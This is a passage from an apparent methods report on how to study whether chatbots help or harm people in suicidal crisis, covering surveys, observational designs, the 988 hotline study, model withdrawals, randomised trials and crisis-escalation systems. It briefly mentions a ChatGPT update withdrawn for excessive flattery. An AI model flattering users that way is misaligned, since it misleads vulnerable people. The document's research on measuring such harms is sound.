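Better surveys could fix several of these problems, starting with whom they ask. A household panel like RAND's avoids relying on satisfied users, but it contains few people in crisis. If 1% of respondents had discussed suicidal thoughts with a chatbot in the past month, a survey of 1,000 would find about ten of them, and finding 400 would take about 40,000 respondents. Companies could reach this group more easily by inviting a random sample of the users who had such a conversation, including those who never used the chatbot again. An outside body should run the survey, since a company has an interest in the answers.

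The recall period should be fixed and short, such as the past 30 days. Asking whether something has "ever" happened mixes experiences with different versions of the product and includes old events, whereas a 30-day count can be compared with the number of people who had such conversations in the same month. Researchers already have suitable questions. *Investigating the Impact of Lived Experience Stories on Self-Harm*, an online experiment, recorded how recently participants had had suicidal thoughts and used a standard questionnaire on where they had sought help and another on where they intended to seek it.

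Every question about help should have a counterpart about harm, with the same answer options, including "no effect" and "not sure". Half the respondents should see the harm questions first.

| Help | Harm |
|---|---|
| Did the conversation make you less likely to act on suicidal thoughts? | Did it make you more likely to act on them? |
| Did you contact someone because of it? | Did you put off contacting someone because of it? |
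| Did it make it easier to tell a person how you felt? | Did it make it easier to hide how you felt? |
| Did a reply calm you or give you a reason to wait? | Did a reply upset you or encourage you to hurt yourself? |

Many people asked about both benefits and harms would probably report some of each, and their answers would be among the most informative. A user who says that the chatbot calmed them on the night of a crisis, and that they then put off seeing a doctor, gives researchers more information than a helpfulness rating could.

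The question "Would you have died without the chatbot?" calls for a guess. Respondents can more reliably say whom they had already told, whether they had arranged to see anyone, and how they got through their previous crisis, if they did so without a chatbot. Their opinion about what would have happened is still worth recording if the survey labels it as opinion. If users agree to share their transcripts, assessors could judge the chatbot's replies without knowing whether the user had reported help or harm. Most claims that a chatbot saved a life would then get the same grade, "possible", as most claims that one caused a death.

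Follow-up matters because the effect on a single evening may not last, and because users can drift into crisis gradually, as Morrin and colleagues describe. Researchers could repeat the questions after a week, a month and six months to see whether people who felt helped later contacted a person or came to rely on the chatbot alone. They would need contact details to do this, so the survey could not be anonymous. Ueda's team kept their survey anonymous, which may have made people more candid about suicidal thoughts but left the researchers unable to help anyone who disclosed them. A follow-up study would also need clinicians on call, and some people would answer less honestly or refuse to take part.

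Survey participants who stop replying are the hardest to assess. If 300 of 1,000 are silent after six months, most will have lost interest, but a few may be in hospital or dead, and leaving those few out would make the chatbot look safer than it was. To find these cases, researchers could ask participants at the start for permission to check hospital and death records.

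## Comparisons of users with non-users and studies of population trends

Survey respondents can only guess how they would have fared without a chatbot. Researchers can try to estimate this by comparing chatbot users with non-users, the same people at different times, or a whole population before and after a change. Each comparison needs a stand-in for Y(0), the outcome without the chatbot, and the stand-in can be badly wrong.

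### Two studies of AI use and depression

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed an online survey of 20,847 people from April and May 2025. Respondents filled in the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores depressive symptoms from 0 to 27. A score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression. Of those who used AI at least once a day, 32.0% scored in that range, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, gender, income, education and similar traits, daily users had 1.29 times the odds of scoring 10 or more (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46).

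The average difference was about one point on the scale, and social media use did not explain it. Personal use of AI was associated with more symptoms, but use for work or school was not. Perlis and colleagues write that their results fit two explanations equally well: AI made people depressed, or depressed people turned to AI for comfort. They also could not rule out other differences between the groups, such as earlier psychiatric diagnoses.

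A few months later the same team published *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026), which found no effect. It uses target trial emulation, in which researchers write a protocol for the trial they would like to run and then follow it as closely as existing data allow. The team's data came from three rounds of the same survey project, between June 2024 and January 2025.

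| Part of the protocol | The trial one would run | The emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | US adults willing to be assigned | 19,099 adults who answered a baseline survey |
| Strategies | Use AI several times a week or more, or use it less or not at all | The same, according to what each person reported at baseline |
| Assignment | By lottery | By the person's own choice, with weighting to compensate |
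| Start of follow-up | The day of assignment | The baseline survey |
| Outcome | PHQ-9 score at a later visit | PHQ-9 score in a later survey |
| Comparison | Average difference between the groups | The same |

The researchers record AI use first and depression later, so they avoid counting someone as a heavy user who took up AI only after becoming depressed. In an ordinary survey, people report both on the same day, so researchers cannot tell which came first.

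When people are not randomly assigned to use AI, analysts can use weighting to make heavy and light users comparable, but only on traits the survey measured. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 people are depressed at baseline. Of these, 30 use AI heavily, compared with 90 of the other 900. As a result, 25% of the heavy users are depressed at baseline, but only 8% of the rest are. The analyst weights each person by the inverse of the share of similar people who made the same choice. Each depressed heavy user counts as 3.3 people and each other heavy user counts as 10, so the 120 heavy users represent 100 depressed people and 900 others, as in the whole population. The same calculation balances the light users.

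At follow-up, the frequent users scored 0.18 points lower than the others, with an interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher. The upper end is well below the one-point gap in the ordinary survey, so an average effect of that size is unlikely, although the two studies used different cutoffs for heavy use. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes the researchers' conclusion that earlier findings "may have arisen from confounding".

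### What the null result leaves open

Only 3,109 of the 19,099 participants (16.3%) returned for follow-up. If frequent users returned at the same rate as the others, fewer than 500 of them did so. As in any follow-up survey, those who dropped out may have fared worse. Analysts can give more weight to returning participants who resemble the missing ones, but this fails if people left because of something that happened after the baseline survey.

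The exposure was any use of AI, so someone who drafted emails with it every morning counted as a frequent user, while someone who had one long conversation about suicide did not. Other surveys suggest that this measure misses important differences between users. In *Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, overall use was not linked to depressive symptoms, but students who used AI for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms and those who used it to search for information had slightly fewer. A survey of 952 people, *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, found almost the same level of distress from psychosis-like experiences in users and people who had never used AI. Among users, however, those who used it several times a day scored far higher (21.8 against 12.7).

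An average over all frequent users can hide a large effect on a few. Suppose 5% of them talk to AI about a personal crisis and this raises their score by five points, a serious worsening. The average would rise by only 0.25 points, well within the interval. A benefit of the same size would be just as hard to detect.

The study did not use suicide as an outcome and was too small to do so. At the US rate of about 15 deaths per 100,000 people a year, one or two of the 19,099 people studied would die by suicide in six months. The data also end in January 2025, before the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew for excessive flattery. The study is good evidence that ordinary AI use did not make the average American adult much more depressed in 2024, but it provides very little evidence about people in suicidal crisis.

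### When the crisis comes first

Suppose a man loses his job on Monday. By Wednesday he is thinking about suicide, and that night he opens a chatbot. On Friday he attempts suicide. A researcher with perfect records of chatbot use and hospital visits would see a conversation followed two days later by an attempt.

The job loss contributed to both his use of the product and his suicide attempt. This is confounding by indication, because he used the product as a result of the condition that raised his risk. There is also some reverse causation. Suicidal thoughts are often an early stage of an attempt, so the process that led to Friday's attempt had already begun when he started typing. Recording the conversation before the attempt does not solve this, and neither does adjusting for a questionnaire he filled in last summer, when he was well.

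The resulting bias can be very large. In an invented example, a group of people lives through a combined 100,000 weeks, of which 1,000 are crisis weeks. The risk of a suicide attempt is 2% in a crisis week and 0.01% in any other. People confide in a chatbot in half of the crisis weeks and in no other weeks, and the chatbot has no effect on their risk. Attempts then follow in 2% of the weeks with a conversation and 0.02% of the weeks without one, so chatbot use appears to multiply the risk by 100. Even if the chatbot halved the risk in the weeks when people used it, it would appear to multiply the risk by 50.

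Careful matching reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep". They examined each person's posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They matched these people with users of general chatbots, users of voice assistants and people who had not posted about AI, based on posting habits, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress. Language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased among the Replika users relative to these groups.

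This comparison is much fairer than the raw one because the groups had looked alike over the previous year. But a divorce in the week before someone downloads Replika could lead to both the download and the darker posts, and it would barely change that person's average for the year. A person's first post in a forum is also not their first use of the app, and people may write more openly about loneliness once they find a forum where others do.

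A better comparison group would be people in a similar crisis who turned to something else. The FDA took a similar approach when it compared users of GLP-1 drugs with users of another class of diabetes drug. A study of chat assistants would compare people who disclosed suicidal thoughts to one assistant with people who, in the same month, disclosed them to another assistant or typed them into a search engine. The groups would still differ, since people choose their assistant, but everyone in them would be in crisis. The study would need conversation data from several companies, linked to health records.

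### Comparing people with themselves

The self-controlled case series includes only people who had the event, and compares how often it happened shortly after an exposure with how often it happened at other times in the same person's life. Each person serves as their own control, so the method needs no second group, and anything constant about a person, such as sex, childhood or a long-standing illness, cancels out. Vaccine researchers often use this method.

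The researcher first chooses a risk window, the period after exposure in which the product could plausibly act. Suppose that 200 people survived a suicide attempt during one year, that each had told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts once that year, and that the risk window is the 14 days after the disclosure. If 30 attempts fell inside the windows and 170 in the other 351 days, the relative incidence is

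(30/14) / (170/351) = 4.4

Attempts were 4.4 times as frequent in the two weeks after a disclosure. The result depends on the length of the window. A short window can capture the effect of a reply that encourages an attempt that night, but it would miss a slow withdrawal from friends over months. A long window dilutes any immediate effect.

The design removes stable differences between people, but not changes within a person, such as a crisis. The man who lost his job would contribute an attempt inside the risk window whatever the chatbot wrote. One check is to count the attempts in the 14 days before the disclosure. If there were 28, almost as many as afterwards, the chatbot would be a poor explanation for the peak. Either the crisis had begun earlier, or the attempt itself led people to confide.

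The second possibility breaks the method's assumption that the event does not change later exposure. Someone who survives an attempt may talk to a chatbot about it the next day. This adds attempts to the comparison period just before conversations and makes the chatbot look safer than it is. If a hospital or a parent takes the phone away instead, fewer conversations follow attempts, and the chatbot looks more dangerous than it is.

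Death is the extreme case, because no conversation can follow it. Anyone who confided in a chatbot and died must have confided first, so the deaths all come after the disclosures even if the conversations had no effect. Death also cuts off the rest of the year, which the method needs for comparison. Statisticians have developed versions for events that end observation, but these do not fix the more basic problem that people start the conversation at the worst moment. The method is therefore more promising for non-fatal attempts and emergency visits than for deaths. Nobody appears to have published such a study of chatbots, which would need dated conversations and medical records.

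### The 988 study

National death statistics cover everyone, so they avoid the bias that arises when people choose whether to use a service. In July 2022 the United States replaced its crisis line's ten-digit number with 988 and put about $1.5 billion into the service. Patel, Liu and Jena estimated the effect on deaths in a paper published in April 2026, and AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) describes the study.

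The researchers fitted a seasonal ARIMA model to suicide deaths from January 1999 until the launch. This statistical model predicts each new figure from recent figures, figures for the same season in earlier years and its own recent errors. They then used it to forecast deaths from the launch to December 2024, assuming earlier patterns continued. For ages 15 to 34, the model forecast 39,901 deaths (95% interval 38,924 to 40,878). The actual number was 35,529, or 4,372 (11%) fewer.

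The forecast assumes that the rate would have kept rising, which is a strong assumption, but part of the gap comes from an actual decline. Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026) reports that the rate in this age group rose from about 11 per 100,000 in 2010 to nearly 18 in 2022, then fell to about 15. It also reports that the effect looked slight when the researchers first examined all ages together. They had good reason to look at young people, who use the line most, but a result that emerges after splitting the data deserves more caution than one they had predicted.

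The model contains no information about why deaths rise or fall, so Patel's team made further comparisons. Cancer deaths did not change significantly, and young people in England, where there was no such launch, had no similar fall in suicide. Suicides among over-65s, who seldom call 988, were 4.5% below the forecast. Suicides among young people were 18.2% below the forecast in the ten states where answered calls grew most (by 146%) and 10.6% below it in the ten states where calls grew least (by 24%).

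The difference between states is evidence that 988 reduced deaths, but it also suggests that much of the fall had other causes. If the relationship between call growth and deaths is linear, a state with no growth in calls would still have seen deaths about 9% below the forecast. This estimate is a crude extrapolation from two groups of states, and the launch may have helped in ways that call numbers do not capture. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer of Syracuse University also notes in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* that the growth in calls is unlikely to be random, since states that promote the line may also invest in other prevention.

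Another change was OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, four months after 988 began. ChatGPT was available for 25 of the study's 30 months, and young adults took it up quickly. The same forecast could therefore be used to credit ChatGPT with all 4,372 fewer deaths. The best argument against doing so is that ChatGPT became available in England at the same time without a comparable fall in deaths. But the trend does not rule out harm from chatbots either. If 988 and other changes had prevented 4,872 deaths and chatbots had caused 500, there would still be 4,372 fewer deaths.

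### Changes that users did not choose

A natural experiment is an event outside people's control that changes their exposure, so a sudden crisis cannot have caused the change. Several such events have affected chatbots or could do so.

| Event | What a study needs | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Exact times, many outages, and hourly outcomes such as crisis line contacts | No study found |
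| Character.AI's limits on minors | Users' true ages, a slightly older comparison group, and data on switching to other apps | Reddit posts only |
| Withdrawal of a model | Records of who lost access and when, linked to health outcomes | Reddit posts only |
| Safety feature released in stages | Release dates by place or user group, with outcomes for the same units | No study found |
| Regional ban | A similar region without a ban, and a measure of how many people evade it | No study found for suicide |

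Outages come closest to removing access at random, since users cannot foresee them, but they are short. The United States has about six suicides an hour, so a four-hour outage covers about 23, and chance alone could move that number by 40% in either direction. Crisis line contacts would be a far better outcome to measure. *Young adult suicide rate down 11% over 2.5 years* (Shastri, 2026) reports that the US government expects about 11 million contacts with the 988 crisis line in a year. That is about 5,000 in four hours, which chance would move by only about 3%, although ordinary daily swings add more. A rise in contacts during ChatGPT outages would be good evidence that some people use it in place of a crisis line, but it would not show which served them better.

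The closest study so far is *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), in which ten South Korean knowledge workers kept diaries while giving up chatbots for four working days. They stopped voluntarily, and the study was about their work.

Withdrawals last longer and have attracted more research. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) listed 30 occasions when a company altered or removed an AI that people used for companionship. For 19 of them, they analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They projected each forum's earlier trend forward and used forums on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider shifts in mood.

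When a change occurred, the odds that a post contained suicidal language rose by an average of 11.5%, with an interval from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. The increase was larger when users lost something that had sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic role play. These figures measure public posts, not attempts or deaths, and the forums may have drawn in upset users who seldom posted before. Do and colleagues also included events only if they had provoked documented complaints, except where people lost access completely. This probably exaggerates the average reaction, as they partly acknowledge.

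The Reddit study tests the effect of suddenly removing a companion, which matters to any company or regulator considering it. But even a perfect measurement of users' reactions to the removal would not show the net effect of having a companion. People who stop some antidepressants abruptly can feel worse for a while, whether or not the drug was helping them. Similarly, users might be distressed for two weeks after losing a chatbot that had been isolating them for a year.

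Researchers could make a better comparison using changes in access to GPT-4o. OpenAI replaced it as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, then temporarily restored it for paying users only, after protests, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). Paying and non-paying users differ in income and attachment to the model, but researchers could compare how each group's outcomes changed from its own earlier level. This difference-in-differences design assumes that the two groups' outcomes would have changed in parallel if their access had not differed. OpenAI holds the records of who had access, but no outside group appears to have used them for this purpose.

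Character.AI's rules suit the same design. The company first limited users under 18 to two hours a day and then, from 25 November 2025, ended their open-ended chats. Researchers could compare 16- and 17-year-olds with 18- and 19-year-olds before and after these changes. The main obstacle is that young people can register with a false age, as *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes, so some kept access they were supposed to lose. Others will have moved to another app. Both would shrink any difference between the age groups, and the study would measure the effect of the rule rather than the effect of the chatbot. Some of the users quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) described the restrictions as the loss of a way of coping and wanted time to adjust, so a study should look for harms from the restrictions as well as benefits.

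App reviews are a poor substitute for health outcomes. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) linked 210,840 reviews of Character.AI to the version in use at the time. Ratings rose and fell between versions, but the complaints were mostly about malfunctions and errors, and only a subset mentioned psychological effects or addiction.

Releasing a safety feature in some countries months before others would allow a cleaner test, as the gradual spread of Facebook across US colleges did for social media. Companies would have to publish the release dates, and they could also randomize the order of countries. Bans are rarer and harder to interpret. Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks in April 2023. But Italy has roughly 4,000 suicides a year, or only about 300 in four weeks, and few people then relied on ChatGPT for support.

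Without a sudden event, researchers can look for an accident that made a product more popular in some places. *Social media and suicide* (Du and Renault, 2024) used the 2007 South by Southwest festival in Texas, which helped to launch Twitter. Counties where more of the festival's followers joined Twitter that month still had more users eight years later. If the festival affected suicide only through Twitter, researchers can use these extra users to estimate Twitter's effect. Du and Renault found no significant relationship with suicide rates after adjusting for the counties' other characteristics. Their main analysis covered only 425 counties, because the authorities withhold suicide counts from one to nine to protect privacy. A similar study of chatbots would also lose most small counties, and nobody appears to have found a comparable accident in how chatbots spread.

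### How small an effect national deaths could reveal

The forecast in the 988 study shows how precise this kind of evidence can be. It predicted 39,901 deaths, with an interval of plus or minus 977, or 2.4%. A change smaller than that, about 390 deaths a year among Americans aged 15 to 34, would normally be indistinguishable from an error in the forecast. The true effect would need to be about 3.5%, or 560 deaths a year, to have an 80% chance of being detected. Most of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about the future trend, which a larger population does not remove, and less than half comes from chance variation in the number of deaths. If the same percentages applied to all ages, an effect would need to be about 1,700 of the country's 50,000 suicides a year to have that 80% chance of detection.

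Those figures refer to the whole age group, but only some of its members confide in a chatbot. Suppose these users account for 10% of the deaths that would have occurred without chatbots. Chatbots would then have to raise or lower these users' risk by about 35% to change the age group's total by 3.5%. If these users accounted for only 3% of deaths, even a doubling of their risk would probably go unnoticed.

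These estimates are optimistic because they assume the change arrives on a known date, as 988 did. Chatbot use grew over several years, and a gradual effect is much easier to mistake for an unrelated change in the trend. National totals also show only the net effect, so deaths that chatbots caused and deaths they prevented would offset each other.

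## Randomised trials and product experiments

A randomised trial randomly assigns people to use a chatbot or not, which avoids the confounding that weakens comparisons of users with non-users. Researchers have run several such trials of chatbots for depression and anxiety, but these trials have mostly excluded people in suicidal crisis.

### Trials of therapy chatbots

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the trial of Therabot, a therapy app built on generative AI. Researchers gave 106 adults the app and compared them with 104 who had no access. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% in users with depression and 31% in those with generalised anxiety. These percentages overstate the app's effect because they compare users with their own starting scores. People tend to join a trial when they feel bad, and some would have improved without the app.

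The research team supervised the conversations closely. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, report that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, or about once for every seven users, and 13 times to correct a reply. The trial excluded people under treatment for active suicidality, according to its registry entry, Veeva's *Chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*.

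Two trials published in 2026 add a general assistant and a much larger sample. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues) compared a therapy app, ChatMind, with ordinary ChatGPT. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues) tested Kai, a support chatbot that works inside messaging apps.

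| | Therabot | ChatMind and ChatGPT | Kai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 210 US adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder | 147 English-speaking adults | 977 distressed students in Israel |
| Compared with | No access to the app | Questionnaires only | Group therapy, and a waiting list |
| Length | 4 weeks, then 4 more without prompts | 3 weeks | 12 weeks, with a check 3 months later |
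| Main result | Symptoms fell more than in the comparison group | Depression lower by 0.47 standard deviations with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT | Anxiety about 2 points lower (on a 21-point scale) than in either comparison group |
| Excluded | People being treated for active suicidality | People being treated for any psychiatric condition | People who were acutely suicidal, in psychotherapy or on psychiatric medication |

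The ChatGPT result is the most relevant to general assistants, but the evidence is weak. Kuta's team compared ChatGPT with the questionnaire-only group on four scales and found a significant difference on one (P = 0.02), without correcting for the number of tests. The groups barely differed on a second depression scale. The team recorded no safety incidents, but with only 60 people in the ChatGPT group, serious incidents could affect as many as one user in 20 without any occurring in the trial.

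In the Kai trial, anxiety fell by 0.9 points among chatbot users and rose by about 1.2 points in both other groups. More than half of the apparent benefit therefore comes from the comparison groups getting worse. This can be a real benefit if Kai protected students during a stressful term, but it is odd that 12 weeks of group therapy did no better for anxiety than a waiting list. The team registered the trial a month after it began collecting data. ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes* identifies Shoshani as chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai.

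A second paper, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, reports on 995 students, with nearly the same dates and results as the first. The two papers probably describe the same trial, so a reviewer who counted both would give it double weight.

Patients waiting for treatment may respond less well to chatbots than volunteers do. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial of the chatbot Wysa, which may not have used generative AI, among people on a British waiting list for talking therapy. Of 2,161 patients screened, 76 entered the trial and 30 of those dropped out. After 12 weeks, depression scores had improved by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it.

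### Why these results do not carry over to general assistants

A trial tests a particular configuration of a chatbot, as well as the underlying model. In *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025), researchers assigned 60 Afghan women to GPT-4 with instructions to be an empathetic, trauma-sensitive listener, to GPT-4 without those instructions, or to a waiting list. Anxiety and depression fell significantly only in the group whose chatbot had the instructions. Kuta's team found no significant difference between a therapy chatbot and plain ChatGPT, but both trials were so small that chance could explain why their results differed.

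Supervision matters more for people in crisis. Licensed clinicians reviewed Kai's high-risk conversations as they happened, and Therabot's staff were ready to intervene, so trials of these chatbots measure the combined effect of the software and the staff. Most users of general assistants have no such supervision, and providing it would require many clinicians. If a clinician spent half an hour on each of the roughly 1.2 million people a week whose ChatGPT conversations show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, the work would take about 15,000 full-time clinicians.

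The pattern of use differs too. Kuta's team asked participants to have nine conversations over three weeks, and only 62% of the ChatGPT group and 39% of the ChatMind group completed them all. Sophie Rottenberg confided in ChatGPT for months. A three-week trial would miss a gradual withdrawal from friends. In the Kai trial, the loneliest students used the chatbot about twice as much as the least lonely, and heavier use was associated with larger improvements. Shoshani's team nevertheless warns that strong attachment to a chatbot might deepen loneliness over time.

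The trials exclude the people in whom a chatbot is most likely to cause or prevent a death. This is understandable in an early trial, but it is the most serious limitation. The results are reasonable evidence that some supervised chatbots relieve mild or moderate distress for a few weeks, but they provide almost no evidence about suicide.

### Flagging users and calling them

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, October 2026) followed users of Sona, a mental health chatbot whose safety system alerts human clinicians. Participants came from websites that pay people to take part in research, and some had suicidal thoughts.

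In the first phase, an alert went out when a user reported any thoughts of self-harm or being better off dead on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. The second phase admitted only people with at least mild symptoms and also used a language model to check each finished conversation for signs of danger.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| People flagged | 81 (13%) | 172 (26%) |
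| Flagged people whom clinicians reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |
| Completed clinical screens | 22 | 71, covering 53 people |
| Screens that found some suicide risk | 7 (32%) | 41 (58%) |
| Screens that found current suicidal thoughts | 0 | 1 |

More than half of the flagged people never responded, even though clinicians first tried to contact them within about 11 minutes on average, so speed was not the main problem. Adding text messages in the second phase probably helped, since 28 of the 98 successful contacts in that phase were made by text.

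The number of correct flags depends on how a correct flag is defined. The clinicians' screen is positive if someone has had recent suicidal thoughts or has ever attempted suicide, so an old attempt can make a flag look correct. This was the case for two of the seven positive screens in the first phase. A negative screen can also be misleading, because the thoughts may have passed or the person may not want to disclose them to a stranger on the phone. In the second phase, clinicians completed no screen for 119 of the 172 flagged people.

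The researchers also tested the conversation detector on an outside set of expert-labelled dialogues. It caught all 58 with active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged two of 309 harmless ones. But at OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%, about four in five flags from a detector this accurate would be wrong. The study could not measure how many conversations the detector missed among Sona's users, because clinicians looked for missed cases only among people the system had already flagged.

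The flags led to 16 safety plans, which set out what a person will do and whom they will contact if suicidal thoughts return. In the one acute case, clinicians had tried and failed to reach the participant at the start of the study. A month later, the participant triggered another alert and this time replied by text, disclosing current suicidal thoughts and a plan to act on them. A clinician asked the county crisis service for a welfare check. The participant denied intending to die when police visited, and did not go to hospital.

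The call may have saved a life, but the study cannot show whether it did, because every participant had the same safety system and there was no comparison group without it. Of the 83 people who screened positive at the start of the second phase and answered again after 30 days, 45 no longer reported suicidal thoughts. However, such thoughts often pass on their own, and people who did not answer may have fared differently.

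The study was also far too small to detect an effect on deaths. If the 172 flagged people had a 0.3% risk of dying by suicide within a year, the expected number of suicides in 30 days would be 0.04. Even at the much higher risk that Robert Litman described, it would be about 0.25. The study would therefore probably have recorded no deaths whether the system prevented every suicide or none.

### How many people a trial of deaths would need

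The size of a trial depends on how common the outcome is and how much the product changes it. For two equal groups, the usual formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the risks in the two groups. The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the trial's "power") of detecting a real difference.

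Assume that 0.3% of people who disclose suicidal thoughts would die by suicide within a year, and that a better crisis response cuts this by a tenth, to 0.27%. Then

n = 7.84 × (0.002991 + 0.002693) / 0.0003² ≈ 495,000

The trial needs about 500,000 people in each of the two groups. The expected number of deaths is 1,500 in one group and 1,350 in the other. Chance alone would typically move the difference by about 53, so a gap of 150 is large enough to detect, but not by much. EAGLES was far smaller, with about 8,000 smokers.

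The required sample size depends heavily on the assumptions. If the improved response cut deaths by only 5%, each group would need about 2 million people. If participants had only the average American's suicide risk, about 0.015% a year, detecting a 10% reduction would take about 10 million per group. False alarms therefore greatly increase the number of participants a trial needs, because they add people whose risk is close to average.

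More common outcomes need fewer people. All the rates in this table are invented, and each row assumes a relative change of 10%.

| Outcome | Rate in each group | People per group | What the outcome leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide within a year | 0.3% and 0.27% | 495,000 | Non-fatal harm |
| Suicide attempt recorded by a hospital | 3% and 2.7% | 48,000 | Attempts that never reach a hospital; differences between people who attempt and people who die |
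| Emergency visit for self-harm or suicidal thoughts | 6% and 5.4% | 23,000 | Whether the visit reflects a worse crisis or a successful referral |
| Verified contact with a crisis service within a week | 10% and 11% | 15,000 | Whether the contact helped; support from friends and family |

An assistant that persuades more people to go to hospital could increase recorded suicide attempts and hospital visits while reducing deaths. Measuring contact with services could instead make an assistant look more helpful than it is, since it could send thousands of people to an overloaded helpline without making anyone safer. Contact is still the most practical outcome for a first trial, partly because a crisis response affects it directly and might change it by more than a tenth. About 3,800 people per group would be enough to detect a rise in contact from 10% to 12%.

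The service should verify the contact, because people's reports of what they did or intend to do can give a different result, as two trials of nearly the same idea suggest.

### Experiments a platform could run

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, reports a 2017 experiment on Koko, an app where users support one another. The app assigned all 39,450 new users to one of two versions when they signed up, and software and moderators later flagged 1,580 who seemed to be in crisis. Everyone flagged saw a list of crisis services. In one version, the app also asked how likely they were to use the services. If a user said they were unlikely to, the app asked why and responded to the reason. For example, it told users who feared that calling a helpline would bring the police that this happens in fewer than one in 100 cases.

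Several hours later, people offered this extra step were 23% more likely to say they had used a crisis service. But only 41% of the flagged users answered the follow-up, and those at high risk were slightly less likely to answer. Users who had been encouraged to seek help may also have been more willing to say they had.

*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, 2024) tested a similar message in the Netherlands on 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts who were reluctant to contact a helpline. Among the 772 who finished, the tailored message raised their stated likelihood of contacting the helpline later. But when they could click through to it immediately, 33.1% did so after the tailored message and 35.7% after the standard advice, a difference well within chance. The tailored message would therefore have looked successful if the study had measured only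 intentions. Some participants may have contacted the helpline later, but the study was anonymous and could not track this.

A chat assistant could run the same kind of trial. When a user declines a first referral, one version could ask about their safety and continue the conversation, while the other could do the same and also ask what is stopping them from getting help. Chatbots seldom asked that question in the September 2026 audit of 17 chatbots, so the second version would differ from current practice. The company should randomise users rather than conversations, because someone who used both versions would not belong clearly to either group. It should also analyse all users in their assigned groups, including those who stop using the assistant.

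Some platforms are already planning such experiments. A trial record on Syfrah describes one on RallyPoint, an online network for the US military community. It sends members with worrying posts either the usual supportive message or a version that addresses barriers to getting help. Another Syfrah record describes a project with at least 100,000 users that includes micro-randomised trials, which randomly assign each person repeatedly, for example to get a prompt or not on a given day. These trials are suited to measuring immediate effects, such as whether a person opens a link, but they cannot separate the effects of individual prompts on whether that person dies months later.

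Staggered release is another option when a company plans to give a feature to everyone. The company releases the feature to users or regions in random order, and researchers compare those who have it with those still waiting. Randomising by user account usually requires fewer people than randomising by region, because people in the same region share local events and services. For instance, with 10,000 users in each region, a correlation of 0.0001 between the outcomes of users in the same region would roughly double the number of people needed in a simple comparison of regions. The comparison ends once everyone has the feature, so researchers could use an eight-week rollout to measure contact with crisis services but not deaths over a year.

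Companies can randomise who is invited to use an optional feature such as ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, even though they cannot force anyone to use it. If invitations raise sign-up from 5% to 25%, and 10.6% of invited users later contact a service compared with 10% of the others, then the invitation led an extra 20% of users to sign up. The estimated effect of the feature on those users is 0.6 percentage points divided by 0.2, or 3 percentage points. This assumes that the invitation affects users only through the feature, which may be false if it prompts someone to phone a friend without signing up. The trial also needs many participants, because users who ignore the invitation dilute the measured effect.

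Randomised encouragement could also help with the harder comparison between using an assistant and not using one. Researchers could invite a random half of a group of willing adults to spend a month taking their worries to a person first, then compare outcomes between the two halves. The other two designs mainly compare one version of an assistant with another.

Any of these trials could still be running when its original model is replaced, so researchers would do better to test a rule for responding to a crisis, keep that rule fixed through model updates, and record which version of the model each person used.

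### Consent and safety during an experiment

Koko relied on its terms of service for consent, while the Dutch researchers asked each visitor for explicit permission. Asking during a crisis could delay help and drive some people away, but few users expect terms of service to enrol them in a suicide study. A company could ask before a crisis, on a separate screen, and let people withdraw at any time. The wording must be plain, because some users in the Sona study were surprised when a clinician called, even though they remembered the app telling them that one might.

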